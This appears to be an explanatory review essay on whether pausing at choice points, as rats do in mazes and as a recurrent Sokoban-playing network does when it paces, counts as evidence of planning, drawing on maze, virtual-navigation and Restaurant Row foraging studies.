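# Pausing to think in rats and in trained networks as evidence of planning

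## What counts as planning, and the terms needed to study it

Rats that come to a fork in a maze sometimes stop and look back and forth between the arms. At other times they run straight through, as if they had already decided. Psychologists in the 1930s named the pause vicarious trial and error (VTE). *Vicarious trial and error* (Redish, 2016) explains that the name suggested the rat was thinking about the future. Edward Tolman, one of those psychologists, argued that the animal samples the outcome of each option vicariously, which *The hippocampus and exploration* describes as sampling a memory instead of a physical space.

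A trained neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, sometimes does something that looks much the same. At the start of a level, it moves its character in a small circle, returning to the same square, before pushing a box. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call this pacing in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*.

The rat and the network may each pause to work out what would happen if they went one way or the other. But a rat might also stop because two habits favor opposite directions and neither immediately prevails, and a network might circle because circling happened to come before reward during training. Whether such a pause is evidence of looking ahead depends a good deal on what "looking ahead" means, and researchers use several terms for it that mean different things.

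### Planning, and what falls short of it

Planning means choosing an action now by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions. Most fields that study planning define it similarly. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define it as mentally simulating the results of different courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. Classical AI treated it as finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. In neuroscience, Mattar and Lengyel (2022) define it as selecting actions by "the desirability of their outcomes", a phrase that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, quote as close to their own view. Read loosely, that phrase would also cover an animal that repeats whatever action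 was last rewarded. On a stricter reading, the agent must predict outcomes at the time of the choice, and the choice must depend on that prediction.

A small maze illustrates the differences. Its stem leads to a junction, where the left turn leads to a fork with ends A and B and the right turn leads to a fork with ends C and D. For weeks a rat has found food at A, though it has also explored the other arms. The experimenter now moves the food to D, places the rat at D so that it eats there once, and returns it to the stem.

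A rat that runs on a cached policy turns left. A cached policy is a learned mapping from situation to action, which the animal uses without simulating any consequences, and the meal at D has not touched what the rat learned about the junction. Suppose that the rat keeps a value $Q$ for each turn, 1 for left and 0 for right, and after every run shifts the value of the turn it took halfway toward the reward $r$ that it got:

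$$Q \leftarrow Q + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - Q)$$

The value of turning left drops to 0.5 after one empty run, to 0.25 after two, and to 0.125 after three. It never falls below the value of turning right, which stays at 0 until the rat happens to try that turn and finds the food.

A planning rat turns right on the first run because it combines its knowledge of where each turn leads with the news about D. Two left turns lead to A, which is now empty, and two right turns lead to D, where the food is. The pair (right, right) is a plan, a sequence of future actions that the brain or network holds. If the rat produced several such pairs, or parts of them, evaluated each and took the best, it carried out a search. The computation needed for search grows quickly because, as Kuperwajs and colleagues point out, $K$ options at each of $N$ choice points give $K^N$ sequences. That makes four sequences in this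 maze and more than a million after twenty two-way forks. A rat could also form a plan without search in this sense, by starting with one rough route toward D and revising it until it works, without comparing two routes.

Look-ahead, the representation of future states or actions before they happen, is only one part of planning. When a rat takes its usual route to A, its brain activity might represent A before the rat gets there, even though the turn itself comes from the cached policy. The representation would then have played no part in the choice.

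Unfortunately the first run after the food has moved does not settle the matter either. Between the cached policy and full planning lies what modellers call the successor representation, a stored summary of which places tend to follow from which. For each turn the rat keeps a number $M$ for how often that turn has led to each end of the maze, and it values the turn by adding up $M$ times the reward at each end:

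$$V(\text{turn}) = \sum_{\text{ends}} M(\text{turn}, \text{end}) \times r(\text{end})$$

If half of its earlier right turns ended at D, right is now worth 0.5 and left is worth 0. The rat goes right at once, without simulating any steps. To tell it apart from a planner, the experimenter would have to change the corridors as well as the food. For example, the experimenter could close the corridor from the right-hand fork to D, open one from B to D, and let the rat see both changes from nearby. The rat's stored numbers would still give the right turn the higher value until new runs corrected them.

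### Model-free and model-based learning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward, has terms for how the two rats choose. Model-free learning assigns values to actions directly, through repeated pairing of action and reward. Model-based learning builds a model of what follows from what in the environment and uses it to plan. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) describes habitual choice as fast but inflexible, and deliberate choice as slower but more versatile. A model-based system can also find a good action from a state it has never encountered, where a model-free system has no experience to draw on.

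The labels "model-based" and "model-free" are easier to apply to algorithms than to animals. In some of the studies that Kuperwajs and colleagues review, researchers argue that choices that look model-based could come from a more sophisticated kind of model-free learning. Other researchers argue that people who look model-free may be planning with a mistaken model of the task.

In artificial agents, the label "model-free" describes what the engineers built. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns an explicit model of its environment and uses a handcrafted procedure called Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible continuations in that model. Nobody disputes that it plans. A model-free agent has no explicit model, and the agents discussed here have no built-in search procedure either. They have a network, and training adjusts its connection strengths to increase reward.

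Such an agent may still be able to plan. Training constrains what the network achieves but leaves open how it does so. If predicting the consequences of moves earns more reward than reacting to the board, and if the network can do enough computation before it must move, then training may well produce an internal routine that predicts consequences, even though no engineer put it there. Training may also produce something that needs less computation. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that play that looks planned might instead come from complex learned heuristics, rules of thumb that work on the boards in question.

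Decision-time planning helps an agent make the choice it faces now. In background planning, the agent uses a model during training to improve a policy or its value estimates, and it may later apply the result without looking ahead. Bush and colleagues restrict their definition to decision-time planning. This is also the relevant sense for a pause at a fork, because the claim is that the animal or network uses the delay to decide.

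### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In the version of Sokoban that both research groups use, a character moves up, down, left or right on an eight-by-eight grid with walls and must bring four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, but if a wall or another box is behind it, nothing moves. The character cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved. Sokoban has become a standard test for planning programs because a single bad push can be irreversible, whereas a rat that makes a mistake in a maze usually only has to walk further. Computer scientists have also proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

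The agent receives 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off, and receives 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.1 points per step in the set-up of Taufeeque and colleagues, and 0.01 in that of Bush and colleagues. At the higher penalty, an agent that moves in a circle of four steps loses 0.4 points and leaves the board unchanged. Researchers train the agent on 900,000 levels and test it on others, so memorized solutions help little.

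The main network in this research is the DRC agent (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries its own internal activity over from one step to the next. Researchers call the activity that it carries over the hidden state, and it works as a kind of short-term memory. The version that both groups study has three layers and updates them three times for every move. With $x_t$ for the board at move $t$ and $s_{t,n}$ for the hidden state after update $n$, the scheme is

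$$s_{t,n} = f(x_t, s_{t,n-1}), \quad n = 1, 2, 3$$

where $f$ stands for the trained network, and the state after the third update passes on to the next move. The hidden state keeps the layout of the board, with its own set of numbers for each square. This turns out to be very convenient for anyone who wants to look inside.

A pause in such a network is interesting because the updates run on every move, even one that accomplishes nothing, so a circle of four moves gives the network twelve updates. Experimenters can also force extra updates with what Taufeeque and colleagues call thinking steps, on which the network receives the same observation again and its chosen action is not carried out. Pacing, by contrast, is the network's own behaviour, and the network loses points for it.

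### Two definitions of planning inside a network

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They deliberately leave open how the agent makes its predictions, so it could use an explicit world model or anything else in the network that serves the same function. Their definition is therefore close to the one in neuroscience, where researchers can't look inside a rat's brain and find a labelled model.

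Taufeeque and colleagues begin with the plan alone, as the sequence of the agent's actions after a given moment. Since every agent that keeps moving will turn out to have produced such a sequence, most of the work falls to a stricter notion, the causally represented plan. Let $z_t$ be the network's internal state now, $s_k$ a later state of the puzzle and $a_k$ the action that the agent takes there. A simple statistical model $m$ must be able to predict the action from the other two with sufficient accuracy:

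$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k), \quad k > t$$

The plan must also change when an experimenter modifies $z_t$, and the later actions must still match what $m$ predicts. If prediction were the only requirement, an agent that merely reacts could qualify, because its move at $s_k$ may follow from $s_k$ in a simple way, regardless of the network's earlier state. The modification requirement excludes that agent because changing $z_t$ would not change its later moves.

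Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish search from having a plan. To search, an agent must generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value. An agent could therefore have a causally represented plan, and even improve it step by step, without searching. Bush and colleagues would probably still say that this agent plans if the improvement responds to where the plan would lead, since they treat avoiding or repairing bad plans as a sign of evaluation. These definitions matter because the two groups examined the same type of network. Bush and colleagues describe its procedure as resembling a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, while Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence by their own account, that it does not search.

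### Place cells, theta and replay

To learn what a rat represents during a pause, neuroscientists usually record from the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place. One cell might fire at the junction of the maze and another halfway along the left arm. Place cells are part of the evidence for a cognitive map, which Patai and Spiers (2021) define as a theoretical construct, the neural representation that lets an animal remember the layout of its surroundings and what happened where.

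An experimenter who records enough place cells can infer the rat's location from their firing, using a statistical method called a decoder. The model $m$ above does a similar job for a network, where researchers call a simple decoder a probe. The decoded location is usually where the rat is, but sometimes it is somewhere else. Interest in VTE grew after researchers found in 2007 that place cells can represent the options in turn while the rat stands still at the choice point.

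Such departures from the rat's own position take two main forms, theta sequences and replay, which differ in speed and in when they occur. The theta rhythm is a regular oscillation in the hippocampus at 4 to 12 cycles per second, prominent while the animal moves. Wang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations*, describe how it organizes the firing of neurons into short segments of path around the rat's location. Each segment, called a theta sequence or sweep, fits into a single cycle of roughly an eighth of a second and often runs ahead of the animal. Replay is the fast reactivation of a path by place cells during brief bursts of hippocampal activity called sharp-wave ripples, mostly while the animal is at rest. The path may lie ahead of the rat, behind it or in another part of the maze.

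Background planning is one possible explanation for replay. A rat that replays a path at a feeding site could be choosing its next move or learning something it will use an hour later. The review *Awake replay* favours the learning explanation and finds only marginal evidence that replay in waking rodents guides the immediate choice.

### What different experiments can answer

By watching behaviour, an experimenter can see when pauses happen and whether better choices follow them, but can only infer what happens during the pause. Recordings from a rat and probes in a network give more direct evidence, because they can identify a path that the animal or network has not yet taken. However, the activity that reveals this path may have no effect on the choice. Causal use means that the represented path helps to produce the behaviour, and an experimenter has to intervene to test for it. In the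 maze with the moved food, the experimenter would disturb the activity that represents the path ahead to D and see whether the rat still turns right.

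## Rats that hesitate at choice points

Evelyn Gentry wrote her 1930 master's thesis on the hesitation of rats at junctions. She and Karl Muenzinger called this behavior vicarious trial and error because they regarded it as a substitute for trying each corridor. Miles (2023) reports in *Hippocampal and prefrontal regulation of flexible decision updating during memory-guided learning* that Gentry and Muenzinger found rats were more likely to hesitate while learning, and that the more efficient learners tended to hesitate more.

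Tolman had already described such hesitation in 1926 and likened it to conscious awareness. He thought awareness required a representation of results that could become "determiners for or against the act". *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes one of his experiments, in which rats chose between a black door with a reward behind it and a white door with an empty room behind it. Tolman counted how often a rat moved its head from one door to the other on each trial. The count rose when the rats began to learn and fell once their performance had stabilized. *The hippocampus and exploration* reports that he divided this process into three phases. Rats first choose at random without hesitating, then hesitate a great deal while their choices improve, and finally stop hesitating when they rarely make mistakes.

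Tolman used these observations to argue against the view that stimuli alone determine what an animal does. VTE rates could change even when the stimuli stayed the same, so he thought the rat must be doing something more active than comparing what it saw. This is a good argument against a fixed reflex but a weaker one for imagination, because training changes a rat's habits and the values it attaches to each door, as well as its knowledge of what lies behind the doors.

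### How researchers score a hesitation

Tolman counted head turns by eye. Most laboratories now track the head from above and compute a score called IdPhi, the total change in the direction of the head's movement as the rat passes the choice point. If $dx_t$ and $dy_t$ are the changes in the head's position at video frame $t$, then

$$\phi_t = \operatorname{arctan2}(dy_t, dx_t), \qquad \text{IdPhi} = \sum_t |\phi_t - \phi_{t-1}|$$

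A rat that curves smoothly from the stem into the right arm turns through 90 degrees and scores 90. If it first swings 60 degrees to the left, it must then swing 150 degrees to reach the right arm, so it scores 210. In *Interactions between deliberation and delay-discounting in rats*, Papale, Stott and colleagues (2012) converted each score into standard deviations from that session's average, a measure called zIdPhi. The conversion makes different rats comparable, but it removes any day-to-day difference in overall hesitation.

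IdPhi contains no term for time, so a rat that stands motionless for two seconds and then turns right scores about the same as one that makes the same turn without stopping. Papale and colleagues nevertheless found that zIdPhi correlated with the length of the pause and with what human observers scored as VTE. IdPhi also depends on which part of the body is tracked. In *Mice learn to avoid regret*, the camera followed the centre of the mouse's body, which moves very little when only the head turns.

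Researchers disagree about whether the scores fall into two natural groups. Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, found two clear peaks in the distribution of the logarithm of IdPhi, one for laps with VTE and one for laps without. On another task, Miles, Kidder and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*, found that the two groups overlapped too much for the score alone to reliably reproduce human raters' labels. Four trained raters looked at 828 paths from nine rats and marked a path as VTE if the rat seemed to look at least once toward the arm it did not choose. The 142 paths they marked as VTE had higher zIdPhi on average than the other 686.

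Miles and colleagues then trained standard classifiers on several features at once, including the duration of the choice, the spread of the rat's positions and how well a smooth curve fitted the path. The better of two classifiers found 79 percent of the VTE paths, and 92 percent of the paths it marked as VTE were correct. Both figures come from test sets with equal numbers of VTE and non-VTE paths. With the same error rates on all 828 paths, the classifier would find about 112 of the 142 VTE paths and wrongly mark about 47 others, so about 70 percent of its VTE labels would be right. The researchers also dropped every path on which the raters split two against two, so the labelled paths were less ambiguous than the rats' behaviour as a whole.

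### When hesitation rises and falls

Trained rats hesitate most when they start a session. Hasz and Redish used a maze with two choice points in a row, where a choice at the first usually led to one version of the second but sometimes led unexpectedly to the other. On eight of the first ten laps, the rats showed more VTE at the first choice point than they did after lap 50. From lap 10 to lap 50, the difference was not significant. VTE at the first choice point also decreased as the rats repeated a choice. The original abstract mistakenly had "increased", which Hasz and Redish corrected in a *Corrigendum* (2018). At the second choice point, VTE did not vary with the number of repetitions and rose only after an unexpected transition.

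Hesitation also returns when an experimenter moves the reward. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) found that rats with an intact hippocampus showed more VTE before they had located the reward than on later trials. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* lists other conditions in which VTE has been reported, such as outcomes of similar value, varied starting places and conflicting evidence. VTE goes away when a simple rule such as "always turn left at this cue" is enough.

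The effect of a third option is less clear because most of these mazes offer only two. Miles and colleagues caution that their features may not suit mazes with many arms, where rats move in complicated ways anyway. Pezzulo and colleagues included a three-branch maze in their computer simulations, but these cannot establish how real rats behave.

It is also not obvious that hesitating helps. In a later rat study by Miles and colleagues, *Flexible decision-making is related to strategy learning, vicarious trial and error*, VTE preceded correct choices far more often than incorrect ones. But rats that know a task choose correctly most of the time whether or not they pause, so this result should be compared with their accuracy on runs without a pause. According to the journal's note on its *Cover image*, VTE in the same study sometimes led to wrong choices, more often when the rats were behaving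 inflexibly.

### People in virtual mazes

Santos-Pata and Verschure looked for the same behaviour in people in *Human Vicarious Trial and Error Is Predictive of Spatial Navigation Performance* (2018). They asked 20 students to find objects in a symmetrical virtual maze and analysed 62 trials from each. One combination of start and goal came up on 60 percent of trials and another on 28 percent. The students turned their character's head more at the first junction on the rarer route, and less as they learned.

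The title of the study could suggest that looking around makes people better navigators. On individual trials the relation ran the other way: more head turning at the first junction went with a longer route ($r = 0.43$) and a slower one ($r = 0.50$). Squaring these correlations gives roughly 19 and 25 percent of the variation. Some of the relation with time may simply be the time that the turning took, but turning the head adds no distance. The likeliest reading is that students looked around when they did not know the way. Keller, Taylor and Brunyé (2020), in *Uncertainty promotes information-seeking actions, but what information?*, report the same pattern from an earlier experiment, which measured looking around by its entropy:

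$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of time that a person faces direction $i$. Someone who only looks ahead has an entropy of 0, and someone who divides the time equally among four directions has an entropy of 2. People whose entropy was higher as they entered an intersection took less efficient paths.

*Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* (Huynh, Alstatt and colleagues, 2021) tested how 144 undergraduates, 147 online workers and 34 people from the local community chose between waiting and moving on. Most of the testing used a virtual track with a screen at each corner. Each screen offered a short video after a delay, and participants could wait for it or go on to the next screen. When the delay was close to the longest they would usually accept, people took longer to decide and were more likely to stop or change direction.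 Rats and mice also hesitate over such borderline offers in the foraging task on which this one was modeled.

The human measures differ slightly from IdPhi, the rat measure. The students in Santos-Pata and Verschure's study turned a virtual head with a computer mouse and could keep their own heads still. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* counted a VTE event only when the person halted and turned faster than 10 degrees per video frame. A rat could score highly on IdPhi without meeting either condition.

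### Four explanations

The name implies that the rat plans during the pause by simulating outcomes. If so, it should hesitate when it knows the maze well enough to make predictions but has no routine to rely on. This fits Tolman's three phases rather well, because a rat that has never been behind either door has no outcomes to simulate.

A rat could also hesitate because its options have nearly the same cached value, and a small difference takes longer to detect. If so, it should hesitate most when it is indifferent between the arms.

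An explanation based on response conflict assumes even less about the rat. Two learned reactions pull the animal in opposite directions, and its head swings until one prevails. In the 1950s and 1960s, Kenneth Spence and Gordon Bower proposed a version in which the rat turns toward each of two cues it has learned to associate with reward. On this account, hesitation should be greatest when both reactions are strong, whatever the rat knows about the outcomes.

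Finally, the rat may be gathering information. It may look down the corridors for something it doesn't know, such as a landmark. Pezzulo and colleagues propose that it may instead sample its own memory, which would combine information-gathering with simulation. Their model uses active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions both for the reward they should bring and for the uncertainty they should remove. The expected reduction in uncertainty is called epistemic value. In the model, the agent can include VTE as an action in a sequence, as in "perform VTE, then go right".

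Their model also gives a reason for the pause to disappear. An imagined look gives the correct answer about the food with probability 0.85 and costs 0.1 on the model's scale of value. Leave out everything else in the model, and let $p$ be the agent's confidence that the food is on the right. The expected gain in information from one look is

$$I(p) = h(0.85p + 0.15(1-p)) - h(0.85)$$

where $h(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$ measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question. When both arms are equally likely, the look is worth 0.27, well above its cost. When the agent is already 90 percent sure, the look is worth 0.10, about what it costs. If the experimenter then moves the food and the agent's confidence drops, the pause becomes worthwhile again.

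### A pause without look-ahead

The rise and fall of VTE may look like the signature of a deliberating animal, but a comparison of cached values can produce the same course. The usual model of such a comparison is drift diffusion. A running total starts at zero and drifts toward the better option at rate $v$, while random noise pushes it up and down. The animal chooses when the total reaches $+a$ or $-a$. With noise of unit strength, the mean decision time is

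$$T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

With $a = 1$, the mean time is about 0.48 when one option is clearly better ($v = 2$) and about 0.99 when the options are close ($v = 0.2$), so close values alone roughly double the delay. If the rat's head points toward whichever side is currently ahead, the head will also swing back and forth.

Before the food was moved, the rat in the maze valued the left turn at 1 and the right turn at 0. If the drift is twice the difference between the two values, its mean decision time at the junction is 0.48 before the move. After one empty run to the left, the value of left is 0.5 and the mean time is 0.76. The mean time rises to 0.92 after two such runs and 0.98 after three. The rat thus begins to hesitate when the reward moves, even though nothing in the model represents a future place. An observer might well conclude that it had started to think about where the food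 could be.

The decline with practice is just as easy to reproduce. *From Learning to Choosing* discusses an experiment in which rats needed less evidence to decide once they had learned the task, which corresponds to a smaller $a$. If learning raises $v$ from 0.2 to 2 and halves $a$, the mean time falls from 0.99 to 0.19.

Drift diffusion does not exclude look-ahead either, because the model does not specify where the evidence comes from. In *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*, Shadlen and Shohamy (2016) ask what takes up the time in hard decisions. An animal watching a noisy display can gather more evidence by looking longer, but one choosing between two familiar arms may be sampling from memory. Remembering a trip down the left arm would be close to what Tolman had in mind.

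*Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* reports that simulated agents also spent more time at the decision point of a maze than at the start, and relates this to vicarious trial and error (VTE). But the agents turned by rotating in place, and they had to rotate at the junction to enter a side arm, so some of the extra time can be explained without deliberation.

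### Testing the explanations against one maze

Papale and colleagues designed a task on which several of these explanations make different predictions. One arm of a T-shaped maze gave one food pellet after one second, and the other gave three pellets after an adjustable delay. Each visit to the three-pellet arm lengthened that delay by a second, and each visit to the one-pellet arm shortened it by a second, so a rat that alternated between the arms kept the delay steady. The delay began anywhere from 1 to 30 seconds. The rats generally brought it to about 7 seconds by going to the same side repeatedly, then mostly alternated. The analysis of head movements covered 11 rats and 273 sessions.

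VTE was most common on what Papale and colleagues call adjustment laps, when the rat went to the same side as on the lap before. Whether a lap was an adjustment or an alternation accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in zIdPhi, while lap number accounted for less than 10 percent. Rats hesitated most on single adjustment laps in the middle of a run of alternation. If VTE served only to help rats learn the day's conditions, it should have dropped sharply after the first few laps and stayed low.

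The rats also hesitated less when the delay was near the point at which they settled, where the two arms should have been about equally attractive. Papale and colleagues take this as evidence against a slow comparison of close values. They acknowledge, however, that the rats could predict the delay by then and may have been alternating out of habit instead of comparing values. This would also explain why people hesitate over borderline videos, since each offer brings a new delay and they cannot rely on a habit. The adjustment laps are stronger evidence against the value account, because the rats hesitated on them at long and short delays alike.

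Response conflict remains a more plausible explanation of VTE than Papale and colleagues suggest. They argue against sensory conflict, the version Spence and Bower proposed, because cues for a quick reward should attract a rat more strongly than cues for a delayed one, yet VTE increased with the delay. But a rat that has alternated for twenty laps tends strongly to alternate again. If something draws it back to the arm it has just visited, two responses compete, and this happens on the isolated adjustment laps where VTE was highest. The simulation hypothesis also predicts hesitation on these laps, because the rat is departing from its routine.

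The maze does provide good evidence against the simplest form of information-gathering. A series of tones signalled the delay only after the rat had left the choice point and entered a reward site, so the rat could not learn the delay by looking down the arms. If it used the delay to decide, it had to remember or estimate it, as in the account of Pezzulo and colleagues.

In the human maze, by contrast, looking around was probably useful. Only the coloured patches on the walls showed people where they were, and Santos-Pata and Verschure made turning the head faster than turning the body to encourage people to turn their heads when they wanted to see more. Head turning was highest on the first trials and fell steeply over the next two. The students had hardly any memories of the maze to sample on those first trials, and Tolman's rats did not hesitate at that stage. The two behaviours look alike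 and are scored the same way, but they may have different causes.

### What head movements can establish

Records of head movements can rule out explanations that predict hesitation at the wrong time. The isolated adjustment laps, for example, rule out simple exploration. But these records can't show what a rat represents while its head turns. Miles notes that rats may deliberate without VTE, so a straight run doesn't prove habit, and counting only visible pauses may miss some of the planning.

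A better behavioural test could rule out cached values as the explanation for a pause, but it could not rule out a successor representation. Suppose that a rat in the maze with the moved food knows that A is empty, has eaten once at D, and on its next run pauses and then turns right. Its cached values have not changed since its last run, so they explain neither the pause nor the turn. But a rat with a successor representation now values right at 0.5 and left at 0. The difference in value between the turns has halved, from 1 to 0.5, and by the same formula the mean decision time rises from 0.48 to 0.76. This rat also pauses and turns right, without imagining any steps along the way. To distinguish it from a rat that plans, an experimenter needs to find out which places the animal's brain represents during the pause.

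## Foraging tasks that separate deciding from waiting

In a T-shaped maze, experimenters can't tell exactly when a rat starts to decide. The rat may have settled on an arm long before the junction or may still be undecided as it turns. Restaurant Row, a task from David Redish's laboratory at the University of Minnesota, gives the rat new information at a known place and moment, so experimenters can time the decision from that point.

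### A circuit of four restaurants

*Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making* (Steiner and Redish, 2014) introduced the task with four rats. The track was a ring about a metre across with four spokes. The feeder at the end of each spoke always delivered its own flavour of pellet: banana, cherry, chocolate or plain. *Differential processing of decision information in subregions of rodent medial prefrontal cortex* used the same task, with equally nutritious pellets that differed only in flavour.

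In Restaurant Row, the rat ran around the ring in one direction. As it reached each spoke, a tone announced how long it would have to wait there for food, with a higher pitch meaning a longer delay. While the rat stayed, the pitch fell by one step each second until the food arrived. If it left, the offer lapsed and the rat could only go on to the next spoke. Delays varied at random from 1 to 30 seconds for two of the rats and from 1 to 45 seconds for the other two. *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2012) describes an earlier task in which each feeder kept the same delay for a whole session, so a rat could learn what to do at each one and repeat it. In Restaurant Row, the rat had to consider a new delay on every visit.

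Waiting is costly because the session lasts one hour and the rat gets all its food on the track. Suppose that a cherry reward is worth $v$ to the rat and that the rest of the circuit brings in $\rho$ per second on average. Leaving out the time it takes to eat, waiting $d$ seconds for cherry pays only if

$$d < \frac{v}{\rho}$$

With $v = 1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the rat should wait up to 20 seconds. If the other restaurants became twice as rewarding, it should wait only 10.

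The rats behaved as if they had such limits. They usually waited out short delays and skipped long ones. Steiner and Redish fitted a curve to these choices to find each rat's threshold, the delay at which it was equally likely to stay or go. In one session, a rat's four thresholds ranged from 13.6 to 18.6 seconds. Different rats preferred different flavours, but each rat's preferences were stable. When rats skipped, they left within about five seconds however long the delay was, which suggests that they acted on the delay itself and did not wait for the falling tone to reach a particular pitch.

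### An offer zone and a wait zone

In the original design, the countdown begins as soon as the tone sounds, so a rat that leaves after four seconds may have spent those seconds deciding, or it may have accepted at once and then changed its mind.

A later version gives each restaurant two zones. In the offer zone, the tone keeps a constant pitch and the countdown does not run. The animal can skip the offer or accept it by stepping into the wait zone, where the countdown starts. It can still quit during the countdown, but it loses the offer. This lets the experimenter time the first decision separately from any change of mind.

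Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, measure the value of an offer as the animal's threshold minus the delay. Suppose a mouse has a threshold of 18 seconds for cherry and hears a tone that signals a 25-second delay. The offer is worth $18 - 25 = -7$, so the mouse should skip it. If it enters anyway and quits after 3 seconds, 22 seconds remain and the value is still $-4$, so quitting corrects a mistake. If it quits after 12 seconds, only 13 remain, so it has given up a wait worth $+5$, which it would normally accept as a new offer.

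To save time, an animal in this version should never linger in the offer zone. If a mouse thinks there for 5 seconds before accepting a 10-second offer, it eats after 15 seconds, but if it thinks in the wait zone, it eats after 10. Redish and colleagues still report that mice, rats and people spend more time in the offer zone than they need to, and that mice and rats spend more time there as they gain experience. They suggest this is because quitting becomes difficult once an animal has started to wait.

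*Mice learn to avoid regret* followed 31 mice for 70 days, and they took weeks to develop this habit. All delays were 1 second for the first week, and the range then widened in stages, reaching 1 to 30 seconds on day 18. At that point the mice entered most restaurants regardless of the delay, quit many of them, and got much less food. By about day 32 they had restored their intake by running more laps and quitting sooner. They shifted only later to a strategy that prevented these changes of mind, although it didn't get them food any faster. The paper describes this strategy as rooted in deliberation and planning.

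It is certainly not what one would expect of a simple habit, which should get faster with practice. But a slower and better choice does not require planning either. In the drift-diffusion model, with drift rate $v$ and limits at $+a$ and $-a$, the probability of choosing the better option is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}$$

With a drift rate of $v = 0.5$, raising the decision threshold $a$ from 1 to 2 increases mean decision time from 0.92 to 3.05 and accuracy from 73 to 88 percent. A mouse that had only become more cautious would also spend longer in the offer zone and accept fewer bad offers.

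The main result on VTE in this task is ambiguous in the same way. Rats and mice show more VTE when an offer is close to their threshold, and Huynh and colleagues note that in mice VTE is associated with a higher probability of skipping a poor offer. Offers close to the threshold should be difficult for an animal that imagines the wait and the food, but also for one that compares the pitch of the tone with a stored limit.

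### After a missed offer

Sometimes a rat skipped a good offer, with a delay below its threshold, and then met a bad one, with a delay above its threshold, at the next restaurant. Steiner and Redish argue that this sequence should cause regret, because the rat could have done better by acting differently. They compared it with two sequences that should cause only disappointment. In one, the delays were the same but the rat had waited for the good offer. In the other, the rat had correctly skipped a bad offer and then met another bad one.

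Rats that had missed a good offer tended to pause and look back toward the restaurant they had passed, more so than in either comparison condition ($P = 0.00042$). They were also more willing to wait for the bad offer in front of them. Once they got the food, they left after about 15 seconds instead of the usual 25.

The greater willingness to wait is the weakest of these results. Rats that had skipped the good offer were more willing to wait than rats that had accepted it ($P = 0.01$), but they may simply have been hungrier, because they had not just eaten. Rats that had skipped a bad offer had not just eaten either, and the difference from them was less certain ($P = 0.06$). Hunger explains the hurried meals less easily, because rats in both comparison sequences ate at their normal speed.

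Recordings from the same rats also contained activity resembling that seen when they entered the missed restaurant. This makes it more likely that the backward look was related to the lost opportunity, but remembering where it has just been doesn't show that a rat is predicting where it will go. The mice showed a similar effect after a different kind of mistake. When they quit a wait they should not have accepted, they changed how long they would wait for the next offer, how fast they decided on it and how fast they ate.

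### Time already spent

In 2018 Brian Sweis and colleagues reported that mice, rats and people in these tasks are sensitive to sunk costs, which here means time they have already spent waiting and cannot recover. Redish and colleagues illustrate this with two accepted offers. In one, the animal has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second delay, and in the other it has waited 15 seconds of a 25-second delay. In both cases 10 seconds remain until the same food, so the time already spent should make no difference. Yet animals and people were less likely to quit after the longer wait.

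Time spent in the offer zone had no such effect, even though it also used up session time. Redish and colleagues conclude that accepting and quitting come from different decision processes. If they are right, measurements that mix the two could be misleading about both.

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, object that the comparison does not establish a sunk-cost effect. They give the example of an economist who queues for coffee. When she only mildly wants coffee, she avoids a long queue or leaves it early. Observations of her after a long wait therefore come mostly from days when she badly wanted coffee, and on those days she is more likely to stay to the end. This is a form of attrition bias, a distortion that arises when some cases drop out before they can be measured.

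To show that this could happen in Restaurant Row, Ott and colleagues simulated an agent with a fluctuating willingness to wait, $W$. On each trial $W$ starts near the agent's threshold $h$. The agent accepts an offer of $O$ seconds if $W_0 > O$, and then follows

$$W_{t+1} = W_t + \eta_t, \qquad \text{quit if } W_t < O - t$$

where $\eta_t$ is random noise. They set $h$ to 18 seconds, the standard deviation of the starting value to 5, and that of the noise to 3. The agent accepts about 73 percent of 15-second offers, and on those trials its willingness starts at 20.3 seconds on average. It accepts only 8 percent of 25-second offers, and its willingness then starts at 27.3. When 10 seconds remain, it will quit in either case if $W$ falls below 10, but on the 25-second trials it started much further above that limit. So it quits less often after the longer wait, although its rule for quitting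 never refers to the time it has spent.

Redish and colleagues replied with simulations of the same model. Letting the agent accept every offer reduced the attrition bias, but the apparent sunk-cost effect remained at least as strong. Across 36 combinations of the two noise settings, the size of the bias did not predict the size of the effect. They traced the effect instead to the limit for quitting, which falls with every second of waiting, and to $W$, which can drift upward without bound. In their view, these features build sensitivity to sunk costs into the model.

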